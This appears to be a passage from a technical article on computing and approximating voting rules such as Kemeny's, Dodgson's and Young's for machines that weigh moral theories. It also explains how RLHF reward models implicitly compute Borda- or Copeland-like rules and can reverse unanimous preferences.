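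Data reduction makes the problem smaller before the solver starts. If every option in one group beats every option in another, all Kemeny rankings put the first group on top, so the program can solve the groups separately. Another test settles the order of individual pairs. Suppose a majority prefers x to y, but a ranking puts y above x with some options between them. Moving x up past y, or y down past x, satisfies that majority but may override others that involve the options in between. If the margin of x over y is larger than the possible loss from overriding them, no Kemeny ranking puts y above x. Settling one pair leaves fewer options that could lie between others, so the program repeats the test until it settles no new pairs.

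*Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation* (2025) improved the pair test by choosing the best weighting of the two moves, where an earlier version weighted them equally. Phung and Hamel ran it on a MacBook Air with the commercial solver Gurobi, using about 5,300 profiles with 20 to about 1,000 options from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. All but four finished within the limit of 300 seconds of solving time.

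The table gives average times for profiles with a fairly high level of disagreement. The comparison method splits the options into groups by majority but does not use the pair test. Phung and Hamel did not run it on profiles with a group of more than 200 options, because it often exceeded the time limit.

| Options (average) | Profiles | With the pair test | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–80 (35) | 59 | 0.12 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
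| 81–120 (115) | 714 | 0.11 seconds | 5.3 seconds |
| 121–160 (131) | 511 | 0.12 seconds | 6.3 seconds |
| 161–700 (307) | 600 | 0.52 seconds | 27 seconds |
| 321–1,080 (356), with a group of more than 200 | 266 | 1.0 second | Not run |

The largest profiles with the most disagreement took an average of 3.5 seconds, not counting those that ran out of time. These problems are far larger than the 30-option problems that Bredereck's programs could handle, although the profiles are different and computers have also become faster.

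Phung and Hamel also generated 2,400 artificial profiles with 100 options and between 5 and 20 voters. They used the model behind Condorcet's argument for Kemeny's rule, in which voters make independent errors about a correct ranking. The solver solved all but four profiles within 300 seconds. Those four all had five voters and almost random rankings.

Data reduction is less effective with few voters. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2026) reports results for profiles with 50 options and considerable disagreement. With 20 voters, the tests settle 98% of the pairs, and the largest group left to solve averages about 10 options. With five voters, they settle 82%, and the largest group averages 45.

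Commercial solvers may not find the exact winner, because they round numbers as they calculate. Phung and Hamel warn that on difficult profiles these solvers can return a ranking slightly worse than the best one. The pair test can be done entirely in whole numbers, so rounding errors don't affect its conclusions.

### A handful of moral theories

A vote among three to five moral theories has few enough options to solve exactly if somebody has already drawn up a list of about 20 actions or fewer. The table of subsets then gives the exact Kemeny ranking in about a tenth of a second. Its running time depends only on the number of options, not on the theories or credences. With 15 actions, a machine like Stenseke's self-driving ambulance would always have the ranking within about two thousandths of a second. An integer-programming solver may be faster on most profiles, but it has no such guaranteed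 time limit.

It is less clear that the theories would nearly agree. In Jane's case, the five theories disagree with one another on an average of 3.4 of the six pairs of options, while random rankings would disagree on about three. The bound from the average distance is then 16⁴ = 65,536, although there are only 24 rankings to try. Philosophers design such cases to bring out conflicts, so the theories would probably agree more about a list of everyday actions. Unanimous judgments would then split the list into smaller parts.

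Whether the preferences are single-peaked depends on the decision. Julia's theories satisfy the condition, but Jane's don't, nor do the theories of the manager choosing among three job applicants. A designer therefore can't assume in advance that the condition will hold.

The results about typical profiles hardly apply here, because moral theories are not random draws and the guarantee for the greedy Dodgson algorithm requires many thousands of voters. But a machine with three theories as voters does not need that guarantee, because Dodgson's and Young's rules take polynomial time for any fixed number of voters.

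The exact winner is harder to find when a machine consults five theories about a hundred actions. The table of subsets is far too large, and the only artificial profiles that Phung and Hamel's solver failed on had five voters and a hundred options. The solver still finished most profiles of that size in less than five minutes, even when the rankings were close to random. If the machine has to act within a second, its designers would need to shorten the list of actions or accept a ranking that may not be the best.

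## How close can a fast algorithm come, and does it keep the right winner?

A machine that must rank a hundred actions within a second may not have time to find the exact Kemeny ranking. An approximation algorithm finds an answer in polynomial time and guarantees a limit on how much worse it can be than the best one. This limit is usually an approximation ratio. For example, an algorithm for Kemeny's rule with a ratio of 2 never produces a ranking with more than twice the weighted disagreements of the Kemeny ranking.

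### Borrowing one voter's ranking

The simplest method is to pick a voter at random, with probabilities equal to the voters' weights, and adopt that voter's ranking. Measure a ranking's disagreement on a pair of options by the total weight of the voters who order that pair the other way. The method's expected total disagreement is at most twice the minimum possible. To see why, suppose the minority on a pair has weight p. The adopted ranking sides with the majority with probability 1 − p, giving a disagreement of p, and with the minority with probability p, giving a disagreement of 1 − p. The expected disagreement is 2p(1 − p), which is at most 2p, while every ranking has a disagreement of at least p on that pair. Adding up the pairs gives the factor of 2.

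In the 20-voter example, the expected cost is 1.31, and the optimum is 1.20. A program can avoid the randomness by computing the cost of every voter's ranking and keeping the ranking with the lowest cost, which cannot be higher than the average.

The guarantee is stronger for three equally credible theories. On every pair they disagree about, the minority has weight 1/3, so the factor is 2 × (1 − 1/3) = 4/3. Finding the exact Kemeny ranking of three theories is NP-hard, but choosing the best of the theories' own rankings always gives a total disagreement at most a third above the minimum.

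### Sorting by position

Other methods build a new ranking. The footrule distance between two rankings is the total number of places the options move from one to the other. Between a, b, c and b, c, a it is 4, because a moves two places and b and c move one each. The footrule distance is always between one and two times the Kendall tau distance. The ranking with the smallest total footrule distance from the voters therefore has a ratio of 2. Its disagreements are at most its footrule total, which is at most the Kemeny ranking's footrule total, which is at most twice the Kemeny ranking's disagreements.

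Minimizing the footrule total is easy because the amount an option adds to it in a given position doesn't depend on where the other options go. The program only has to match options to positions so that the total is as low as possible, which standard algorithms do in polynomial time. In the example, the best match is a, b, c.

It is even simpler to sort the options by their average position. This is the same as sorting them by weighted wins, the total weight of the voters who prefer an option to each of its rivals, and for complete rankings it is the Borda rule. Don Coppersmith, Lisa Fleischer and Atri Rudra proved that this method has a ratio of 5. Let K be the cost of the Kemeny ranking. The proof has three steps:

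1. The Kemeny ranking's total footrule distance from the voters is at most 2K, so the gaps between its positions and the average positions add up to at most 2K.
2. Sorting by average position makes the total of these gaps as small as possible, so the sorted ranking's gaps also add up to at most 2K.
3. The two rankings are therefore at most 4K apart. Moving from one to the other adds at most 4K to the cost, for a total of 5K.

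Phung and Hamel prove that Copeland's rule, which counts pairwise victories, has a ratio of 4. They also note that it always puts a Condorcet winner first, while the footrule and weighted-wins methods may not. In the earlier case with credences of 0.51 in the ranking a, b, c and 0.49 in b, c, a, the Kemeny ranking a, b, c costs 0.98. Sorting by weighted wins gives b, a, c, which costs only 2% more, at 1.00, but puts b above a, the Condorcet winner.

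### Pivoting

In 2005 Nir Ailon, Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman proposed a method that resembles the sorting algorithm quicksort. It picks a random option as the pivot, puts every option that beats the pivot above it and every option that loses below it, and then repeats this within each part.

This can go against a majority only when the pivot is in a cycle. In the 20-voter example, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. If a is the pivot, c goes above it and b goes below it. The resulting ranking, c, a, b, overrides the majority that prefers b to c. Each option in a cycle is equally likely to be the pivot, so each of the three majorities is equally likely to be overridden. A voter agrees with at most two of the three majorities, so the majorities' weights add up to at most 2 and the minorities' weights to at least 1. On average, the program's ranking therefore has at most twice the unavoidable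 disagreement with the voters.

Pivoting and borrowing do badly on different pairs. If nearly everyone agrees about a pair that pivoting orders correctly, pivoting pays only the minimum, but a borrowed ranking can pay almost twice as much on average. If pivoting overrides a two-thirds majority in a cycle, it pays 2/3 for that pair, twice the minimum of 1/3, while a borrowed ranking pays 4/9 on average, or 4/3 of the minimum. If a program pivots with probability 2/5 and borrows with probability 3/5, the expected cost is 8/5 of the minimum in both cases:

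- 2/5 × 1 + 3/5 × 2 = 8/5
- 2/5 × 2 + 3/5 × 4/3 = 8/5

Running both methods and keeping the ranking with less total disagreement is at least as good as running either one alone. Ailon and colleagues used a finer analysis to prove an approximation ratio of 11/7 for a randomized algorithm.

*Deterministic Pivoting Algorithms for Constrained Ranking and Clustering Problems*, by Anke van Zuylen and David Williamson, removes the random choice of pivot. Their algorithm picks the pivot for which the total penalty on the pairs it misorders is smallest relative to the unavoidable penalty on those pairs. In the example, this pivot is b, which misorders only a and c. *Learning to Predict Combinatorial Structures* (2009) credits van Zuylen and Williamson with a ratio of 8/5 for a deterministic algorithm of this kind, and 4/3 for one that first solves a linear program.

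The table compares the methods on the 20-voter example, where the optimum is 1.20 and the Kemeny winner is a.

| Method | Guaranteed ratio | Cost in the example | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random voter's ranking | 2 on average | 1.31 on average | a (40%), b (35%) or c (25%) |
| Cheapest voter's ranking | 2 | 1.20 | a |
| Footrule | 2 | 1.20 | a |
| Weighted wins (Borda) | 5 | 1.50 | b |
| Copeland | 4 | 1.20 to 1.80 | Depends on how the program breaks a three-way tie |
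| Random pivots | 2 on average | 1.33 on average | a, b or c, each with probability 1/3 |
| Calculated pivots | 2 | 1.20 | a |

### Within any fixed percentage

Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy went further in 2007 with a polynomial-time approximation scheme. For any fixed tolerance, such as 10% or 1%, the scheme provides a polynomial-time algorithm that comes within that percentage of the optimum. *Improved Differentially Private Algorithms for Rank Aggregation* (2025) adapts the scheme to keep individual voters' rankings private, which adds some error.

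The running time has to rise steeply as the tolerance shrinks. Three voters make 1,305 pairwise judgments about 30 options. The Kemeny ranking disagrees with at most half of them, or 652, because otherwise the reverse ranking would have fewer disagreements. The number of disagreements is always whole, so a ranking must be optimal if its number exceeds the minimum by a fraction smaller than 1/652. If the running time grew only polynomially as the tolerance shrank, a program could set the tolerance low enough for any profile and compute Kemeny's rule exactly in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP.

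A program can also bound its error on the particular profile it is given. In the 20-voter example, the minorities' weights add up to 1.00, and no ranking can have a total disagreement below that. If a program finds the ranking b, c, a, with a total disagreement of 1.30, it can calculate without any search that this is at most 30% above the optimum, though the actual gap is 8%.

### Rankings that must obey a rule

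A designer may require some orderings whatever the voters say, for example that "call for help" always ranks above "continue alone". Phung and Hamel study Kemeny's rule with such requirements. Their motivation comes from biology, where an expert may learn, after the laboratory has produced its rankings, that one item must come before another.

The extension of Copeland's rule keeps its ratio of 4, but its ranking may break some of the required orderings. A second method always satisfies them and also has a ratio of 4. It takes the integer program for Kemeny's rule, fixes the variable for each required ordering at 1, solves the program with fractions allowed, and sorts the options by their total fractional wins. If x must rank above y, the constraints against cycles ensure that x does at least as well as y against every other option. Since x also has a full win over y, its total is higher.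 A similar method that rounds the fractions before adding them has a ratio of 8.

Although the paper is about large constrained problems, its experiments use simulated profiles with no required orderings, at most 50 options and at most 21 voters. They test a different method, which uses pairwise tests to split the options into groups, solves the small groups exactly, and puts any group that is still too large in random order. For each setting, Phung and Hamel ran four versions on 100 profiles. These are the results for 50 options, with exact solutions for groups of up to 20:

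| Voters | Average excess over the optimum | Profiles solved optimally, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2% to 1.6% | 19 to 35 |
| 10 | 0.2% to 1.0% | 24 to 82 |
| 20 | 0.01% to 0.26% | 66 to 98 |

With five voters, every version came close to the optimum on average but missed it on most profiles. Phung and Hamel do not report how often the top option was wrong.

### Dodgson's rule: a guarantee that grows slowly

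Under Dodgson's rule, an option's score is the number of swaps it needs to become the Condorcet winner. *On the approximability of Dodgson and Young elections* (Caragiannis, Covey and colleagues, 2012) gives a greedy algorithm that approximates this score. Unlike the greedy algorithm for typical profiles, it always returns an answer.

Here is their example, with dashes for options that x already beats:

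- b, –, –, c, –, x
- b, –, –, x, c
- c, b, –, –, –, x

Option x needs two more votes against b and one more against c. At each step, the algorithm considers every way of moving x up in one voter's ranking. For each move, it divides the total number of places x would have risen in that ranking, including any earlier rises, by the number of needed votes the move gains. It then chooses the move with the lowest ratio. It first raises x two places in the first ranking to pass c, then three places in the second to pass b, then four in the third to pass b again, for a total of nine places. The optimal total is eight, with x rising five places to the top of the first ranking, past both rivals, and three places in the second to pass b.

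To see how far the algorithm can overshoot, suppose the best solution contains a push of k places that gains t needed votes. While all t votes are missing, the algorithm could choose this push and gain them at k/t places per vote, so it uses at most k/t places for the first vote. It uses at most k/(t − 1) for the next, and so on up to k for the last. The total is at most k × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t). With m options, t is at most m − 1, so the algorithm uses at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(m − 1) times as many places as the best solution. This limit is close to the natural logarithm of m. It is 2.8 for 10 options, 4.0 for 30 and 5.2 for 100.

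No polynomial-time algorithm can do much better. The proof uses the problem of choosing the fewest committees so that everyone sits on at least one. Each person becomes a rival against whom x is one vote short. Each committee becomes a voter who ranks its members first, then a long block of other options, then x. Moving x to the top of one such ranking gains a vote against every member of that committee, so the number of swaps needed is roughly the length of the block times the number of committees chosen. An algorithm that approximated the score well would therefore also approximate the number of committees well, which Uriel Feige had shown to be hard. Caragiannis and colleagues conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm has a ratio below about half the natural logarithm of m, unless every problem in NP has an algorithm that takes roughly k^(log log k) steps on inputs of size k. Assuming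 only that P ≠ NP, the limit is still proportional to the logarithm, with a smaller constant.

Simulations give much more favourable results. *Dodgson's Rule Approximations and Absurdity* (2010) proposes a rule that allows fractional changes to the votes and then rounds the scores. In 43 million randomly generated elections, this rule chose a different winner from Dodgson's rule only once.

### Young's rule: no useful guarantee

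Caragiannis and colleagues prove that Young's rule is far harder to approximate than Dodgson's, although it looks simpler. An algorithm for Dodgson's rule can safely make more swaps than necessary, because once x is the Condorcet winner, further swaps in x's favour keep it the winner. Young's rule removes voters instead, and removing one more than necessary may take away a majority x had.

They show that it is NP-complete to decide whether there is any group of voters that would make x the Condorcet winner if everyone else left. Such a group exists whenever some voter ranks x first, so the hard profiles contain no such voter. They also prove that it is NP-hard to approximate the number of removals x needs within a ratio of n^(1−ε), for any fixed ε above zero, where n is the number of voters. Since x never needs more than n removals, a ratio of n guarantees almost nothing, and the theorem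 rules out any substantial improvement on it.

Young's rule can be computed in polynomial time if voters are divisible, so unless P = NP, the resulting scores must sometimes be very far from the scores with whole voters. The divisible version is therefore a different rule, though it may well be the right one for credences. None of these results matters for a machine with three theories as voters, because both Dodgson's and Young's rules are easy to compute when the number of voters is fixed.

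### A good score with the wrong winner

In the 20-voter example, the ranking b, c, a costs 1.30, about 8% more than the optimum, but puts b first instead of a. A tighter tolerance would exclude this ranking. But if the three credences were 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the optimum would cost 1.32 and b, c, a would cost 1.34, so an algorithm with a 2% tolerance could still return the wrong winner.

Long lists make the problem worse. Suppose we add 27 options that all three theories rank below a, b and c, and that the theories disagree about every pair of the new options. Each of these 351 pairs adds at least 0.25 to the weighted disagreement of any ranking, for a total of almost 88. Putting b first still adds only 0.10, which is now about a tenth of a percent of the total. The increase looks this small because the total covers the whole list, even though a machine that has to act needs only the top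 option.

An algorithm with a guaranteed approximation ratio can still put first an option that every theory ranks last. Suppose there are 1,000 options, every theory ranks option z last, and the theories disagree about every pair of the others. Those pairs cost at least 124,625 in total. Moving z to the top adds 999, or 0.8%, so an algorithm guaranteed to come within 1% of the optimum could return a ranking with z at the top. A designer can prevent this by first splitting the options into groups by majority, as exact solvers do, and approximating only within the groups. This also ensures that a Condorcet winner comes first, and Phung and Hamel recommend it for their constrained methods.

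Caragiannis and colleagues prove that, under Dodgson's rule, it is NP-hard to tell whether an option is the sole winner or ranks among roughly the last 6√m of m options. In an example with 185 options and 44 voters, the task is to tell whether an option wins outright or ranks below at least 129 others. This helps explain why earlier researchers kept finding large differences between Dodgson's rule and rules that are easy to compute. For instance, a Dodgson ranking can be the exact reverse of the Borda ranking.

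How much a wrong winner matters depends on what the score measures. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2014), in *Socially Desirable Approximations for Dodgson's Voting Rule*, argue that the ranking is hard to approximate only when many options have very similar scores. They add that if the score measures how good an option is, it is not crucial which of these options wins. This defence is reasonable for Dodgson's rule, which scores each option, but weaker for Kemeny's rule, which scores whole rankings, because putting a terrible option first may barely change a ranking's score.

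The defence also fails if the votes are evidence about a correct ranking. With 2,000 voters in the same proportions as the 20, the ranking b, c, a has 2,600 disagreements and a, b, c has 2,400. If each voter judges each pair correctly with probability 0.6, each extra disagreement with a ranking divides the probability of the votes, given that ranking, by 1.5. The ranking b, c, a has 200 more disagreements, which makes it 8% worse by that count but about 10³⁵ times less likely to be correct.

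### Approximations as new voting rules

An algorithm that sometimes chooses a different winner from the original voting rule is, in effect, a different rule. Caragiannis and colleagues made this point in 2012 and concluded that we should judge such an algorithm by its own properties as well as by its approximation ratio. The new rule may even be better than the original.

Dodgson's rule has major flaws. It is not monotonic, so a winner can lose after a voter moves it up in their ranking, and it is not homogeneous, so copying every voter the same number of times can change the result. But any approximation of Dodgson's rule with a finite ratio elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, because that option's score is zero and any multiple of zero is zero.

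The greedy algorithm can give an option a worse score when voters rank it higher. In one profile, moving an option up two places in four voters' rankings increases its greedy score from seven to ten, although its true score stays at seven. A linear-programming version with the same approximation ratio avoids this, but moving the winner up can still make it lose by helping another option. In the 2014 paper, Caragiannis and colleagues look for the best ratios compatible with the properties Dodgson's rule lacks.

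| Rule | Time | Ratio to Dodgson's score | Monotonic | Homogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgson | Θ₂ᵖ-complete to decide the winner | 1 | No | No |
| Greedy or linear-programming approximation | Polynomial | About ln m | No | No |
| Extended winner set | Exponential | 2 | Yes | No |
| Extended winner set, using linear programs | Polynomial | About 2 ln m | Yes | No |
| Tideman's simplified Dodgson rule | Polynomial | Proportional to m log m | Yes | Yes |

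The extended winner set makes Dodgson's rule monotonic by including every option that would win under Dodgson's rule in some other profile from which voters could reach the present one just by moving that option up. The resulting rule has an approximation ratio of at most 2. Moving an option y up may put it in the way of another option z, but this adds at most one place to each push that z needs. Each of those pushes was already at least one place long, so z's score at most doubles. No monotonic rule can have a ratio below 2, even with unlimited running time. The proof uses a profile in which three options have the same score, and moving any one of them up halves the score of another.

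Requiring homogeneity worsens the approximation much more. A homogeneous rule must choose the same winner when every voter is copied the same number of times. Suppose x ties with many rivals, so it needs one extra vote against each, which can take many swaps. If we make a thousand copies of every voter, x still needs only one extra vote against each rival, while an option that loses outright needs about a thousand times as many votes as before. Because a homogeneous rule can't change its winner between the two profiles, it has to be far from Dodgson's score in one of them. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the approximation ratio of a homogeneous rule is at least proportional to m log m.

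Tideman's simplified rule achieves this ratio with very little computation. It elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the option whose margins of defeat have the smallest total. In the 20-voter example, the totals are 4 for a, 6 for b and 10 for c, so a wins. The weak ratio is not a serious drawback for a machine that weighs moral theories, because it measures distance from a rule that treats credences as indivisible voters. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that any approximation with certain other properties, such as ignoring near-copies of an option, has a ratio that grows at least in proportion to the number of voters. A designer who wants those properties would do better to start with another rule, such as the Schulze method.

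An approximation of Kemeny's rule that returns anything but a Kemeny ranking on some profile must break at least one of Young and Levenglick's three conditions. Those conditions were the best argument for using Kemeny's rule to aggregate moral theories, and an approximation ratio of 4/3 or even 1.01 does not preserve them. An approximation therefore needs its own justification. MacAskill and colleagues give one for the Borda rule, which is among the crudest approximations of Kemeny's rule.

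### Chance and tie-breaking

Randomized methods with similar ratios can treat voters very differently. In the 20-voter example, borrowing a random ranking gives a, b and c a 40%, 35% and 25% chance of winning, matching the share of voters who rank each one first. Random pivots give each option a one-third chance. If the three groups instead had weights of 0.49, 0.26 and 0.25, the cycle would remain and random pivots would still give equal chances. The largest group would have nearly twice the weight of either other group but no better chance of getting its first choice.

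Borrowing gives each stakeholder the same chance of deciding, and nobody gains by lying, because a ballot has no effect unless the program draws it. But the person whose ballot is drawn decides everything. For moral theories, this danger led Ecoffet and Lehman to reject random choice at every step, because over enough decisions a theory with a tiny credence will eventually control one.

With random choice, a machine can also treat two identical cases differently. A patient who loses out may accept a coin toss as fair, but only if nobody could repeat the toss until a preferred option won. To prevent this, the operator could commit to the random numbers before seeing the votes and keep a record of them. Or the program could run a randomized method many times and keep the ranking that disagrees least with the votes, which reduces the role of chance. If it did this with rankings borrowed from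 voters, however, voters could again have a reason to lie.

Deterministic methods have a less visible version of the problem. Phung and Hamel's extension of Copeland's rule breaks ties arbitrarily, which doesn't affect the proof of its approximation ratio but can change which action is chosen. In the 20-voter example, all three options tie under Copeland's rule, so the method could return any of the six rankings. One of them (c, b, a) is 50% worse than the optimum.

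Ties can matter even when the answer is exact. As Peters notes, if there are only two voters, both of their rankings are optimal under Kemeny's rule. A machine that divides its credence equally between two theories and always keeps the first optimal ranking it finds may therefore follow the same theory in every decision, just because a programmer listed that theory first. Tossing a fair coin for each decision would give the theories equal chances, and taking turns would give them equal numbers of decisions. Neither method can produce a compromise between the theories, but the Borda rule might select one.

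## Which rules do systems that learn from people compute?

The methods used to train language models on people's judgments amount to voting rules, though developers rarely set out to choose one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model that gives every response a numerical score, then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. If annotators disagree about which response is better, the scores have to favour some annotators over others.

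### Reward learning as a Borda count

Most reward models follow the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the gap between two responses' rewards to predict the share of annotators who will prefer each one. For responses y and z with rewards r(y) and r(z), the predicted share that prefers y is σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the model.

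These rewards rank the responses by their Borda scores in the idealized case where annotators compare every pair equally often and the model can give each response any reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof.

1. At the best fit, a tiny change in r(y) leaves the loss unchanged. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the predicted shares preferring y to each of the other responses have the same total as the actual shares.
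2. The actual total is y's Borda score divided by the number of annotators, since each annotator gives y one point for every response ranked below it.
3. The predicted total rises with r(y). If we add ½ to every total, for comparing a response with itself, the same increasing function converts any response's reward into its total. A higher reward therefore always means a higher Borda score.

In the 20-voter example, the calculation gives these rewards:

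| Response | Shares that prefer it to its two rivals | Borda score per voter | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.65 + 0.40 | 1.05 | 0.067 |
| b | 0.35 + 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.134 |
| c | 0.60 + 0.25 | 0.85 | −0.202 |

The model predicts that 48% of voters prefer a to b, although 65% do. Rewards put the options on a single scale, so they cannot represent a cycle. The model's predicted margins almost exactly match the Borda part of the margins in Zwicker's split and leave out the cyclic part.

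The next stage of training can turn a small gap in reward into a large difference in behaviour. In theory, it multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the optimization, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If a, b and c start out equally likely and β is 50, the language model gives b 97% of the time, although b's reward is only 0.067 higher than a's.

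Many developers replace the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. A response's share of the votes against each rival is then 1 or 0, and its total is the number of rivals it beats, so the ranking follows Copeland's rule. In the 20-voter example, each option beats one rival, so all three rewards are equal and the language model's earlier preference among the options doesn't change.

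The loss is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, and neither version requires a hard search. But reward learning, like the Borda rule, is sensitive to near-copies, and language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that weights each response by the share of the response space closer to it than to any other response. These weights, like MacAskill's measure on the set of options, depend on how someone decides which options count as similar.

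### Rewards that must generalize

Real reward models cannot store a separate reward for each response, since they have to score responses that nobody has compared. They calculate the reward from a response's features, so changing one response's reward also changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, called linear social choice. Each response has a list of numerical features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Each voter also ranks responses by a weighted sum of these features, using their own weights.

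Under these conditions, training can rank one response above another even though every annotator prefers the other. In a small version of their counterexample, responses have two features, x and y. Fifteen of the 20 annotators rank responses by x + 3y, and the other five rank them by −x.

| Response | x, y | Value to the 15 | Value to the 5 | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 5 | −2 | 1.39 |
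| b | 1, 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.85 |
| c′ | −0.02, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.008 |
| c | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All 20 annotators prefer c′ to c, but the best Bradley–Terry fit is about 0.54x + 0.31y, which puts c above c′. The annotators split 15 to 5 on the other five pairs. Those pairs largely determine both weights, because the loss grows if the reward gap on a disputed pair is either too small or too large. The responses c and c′ are nearly identical, so ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss.

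Ge and colleagues prove that every training method of this kind with a convex loss can fail in this way, except when the loss is degenerate, meaning that a reward of zero for everything would minimize it. Training on majority labels instead makes the reward follow the majorities whenever they are consistent and the features allow it. This method can still reverse a unanimous preference, and so can any linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority.

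Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that the failure persists with more flexible rewards, both polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and bounded parameters. For each polynomial degree, they add enough responses to determine the polynomial, then place two responses close together so that everyone prefers the one with the lower reward. Eight responses are enough for quadratic rewards.

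They also treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. The failure is more worrying here because three principles will often rank two responses the same way, which thousands of annotators will rarely do. A reward model could then score one response higher than another even though it is worse by every principle.

Hollender and Kraiczy find that better data can make training respect unanimity when rewards are linear. This happens when the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly and the two responses in each pair are always the same distance apart. By symmetry, for reward weights of a given length, each voter's loss then depends only on the angle between the reward's weights and the voter's. If the reward reverses a unanimous preference, some other weights are closer to every voter's and lower every voter's loss. Training can still go against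 consistent majorities. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that following majorities is always desirable, because with two principles the result would jump from one to the other as the first principle's weight passed one half. Kemeny's rule jumps in this way with two moral theories.

### Linear versions of Kemeny's and Copeland's rules

A designer could also keep the linear reward but choose its weights by a voting rule. Linear Kemeny picks the weights whose ranking has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters. In the example above, those weights produce the ranking a, b, c′, c, which agrees with 15 of the 20 annotators on every pair and with all 20 on the order of c′ and c.

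Limiting the rankings can make the search easier. With 100 responses and two features, a linear reward can produce at most 9,900 different rankings, so a program can try them all. But the number of possible rankings grows rapidly as features are added. If every response has a feature of its own, all rankings are possible, and linear Kemeny is the same as Kemeny's rule, so it is NP-hard.

Linear Kemeny can still reverse a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues give an example with six voters, seven weights and 20 responses, divided into one pair and six groups of three. The features allow the pair its usual order only if the first weight exceeds the second, the first group of three only if the second weight exceeds the third, and so on around a circle. No set of weights meets all seven conditions. Each voter reverses a different group of three and leaves the pair in its usual order. Reversing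 a group of three overrides three majorities of 5 to 1, which adds 12 disagreements, while reversing the unanimous pair adds only 6, so linear Kemeny reverses the pair. The majorities contain no cycle, and the conflict comes entirely from the features.

Ge and colleagues prefer a rule called leximax Copeland. It fills the ranking from the top, and for each position it picks the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some set of weights could put there. A linear program checks whether such weights exist, and ranking 100 responses takes at most 5,050 small linear programs. A version that also requires every unanimous preference to hold follows consistent majorities where the features allow. The rule lacks the consistency of Kemeny's rule, since two groups of voters can each produce the same ranking separately and a different one together.

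### Can a convex loss replace counting disagreements?

Training methods need a loss that changes smoothly, because they use its slope to adjust the weights. But the number of disagreements jumps when two responses swap places and otherwise stays constant. In classification, researchers solve the same problem by minimizing a convex surrogate, a smooth loss that leads to the same answer as minimizing the number of errors, given enough data. The logistic loss in the Bradley–Terry model is one of these surrogates.

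*The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2013) shows that this approach fails for rankings. A surrogate is consistent if minimizing it always minimizes the original loss. If a consistent surrogate for pairwise disagreements were easy to minimize, a program could minimize it and sort the options by score to find a minimum feedback arc set in polynomial time. No such surrogate exists unless P = NP.

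The 20-voter example shows that the logistic loss is inconsistent, since it ranks b first while Kemeny's rule ranks a first. This can happen without a cycle. When 51% of the weight is on the ranking a, b, c and 49% is on b, c, a, Kemeny's rule ranks a first, as the majority does, but the logistic loss still ranks b first. Duchi and colleagues find that common surrogates can fail even in favourable cases with little noise. They propose combining the partial preferences for each query before fitting a model, and using losses that can be minimized efficiently.

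Another option is to learn the share of people who prefer each response in each pair, without reducing the shares to a single score. *Sharp Analysis of Learning with Discrete Losses* (2018) shows that learning these m(m − 1)/2 numbers for m options is statistically feasible. Finding the ranking with the fewest disagreements from them is still a feedback arc set problem. The system therefore has to solve the hard problem for every new prompt when it is used, instead of during training. With 10 or 15 candidate responses, the table of subsets would solve it in milliseconds.

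In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (October 2026) add a separate correction to each response's linear reward. They use a single linear program to find the smallest corrections that make the rewards respect unanimity and consistent majorities. If the majorities form cycles, they first drop some of them. Finding the fewest to drop is NP-hard, so they use the sorting method, which has an approximation ratio of 5.

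The corrections exist only for responses in the data, so a deployed system can use only the linear part of the reward. To improve that part, Nasipuri and colleagues add a penalty for every pair it orders wrongly. Counting those pairs exactly would require integer programming, so they let the 0-or-1 variables take other values. The penalty then becomes proportional to how far each pair falls short of a required gap, which is another convex loss.

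Their test used data from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator whose users, in groups of five, ranked four statements. The test used 500 of these votes, which contained 2,000 statements, and described each statement with 768 features.

| Reward | All pairs reversed | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program with a penalty | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% | 12 minutes |
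| Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% | 50 minutes |

These percentages cover only the pairs used for fitting, so they do not show how well either reward would rank new statements. The comparison also favours the linear program because it is designed to follow majorities, whereas Bradley–Terry training tends towards Borda scores. The result for unanimous pairs is more informative, since Borda scores with unrestricted rewards would never reverse a unanimous pair.

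### Lotteries instead of scores

When majority preferences form a cycle, any single score has to contradict at least one of them. A maximal lottery avoids this by choosing an option at random, with probabilities that no other lottery beats on average in pairwise majority comparisons. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984.

For the 20-voter example, the lottery gives a a probability of 0.5, b 0.2 and c 0.3. We can check this against each option, using margins of 0.30 for a over b, 0.50 for b over c and 0.20 for c over a:

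- Against a, option b loses by 0.30 and c wins by 0.20, for an average of 0.2 × (−0.30) + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.
- Against b, the average is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.3 × (−0.50) = 0.
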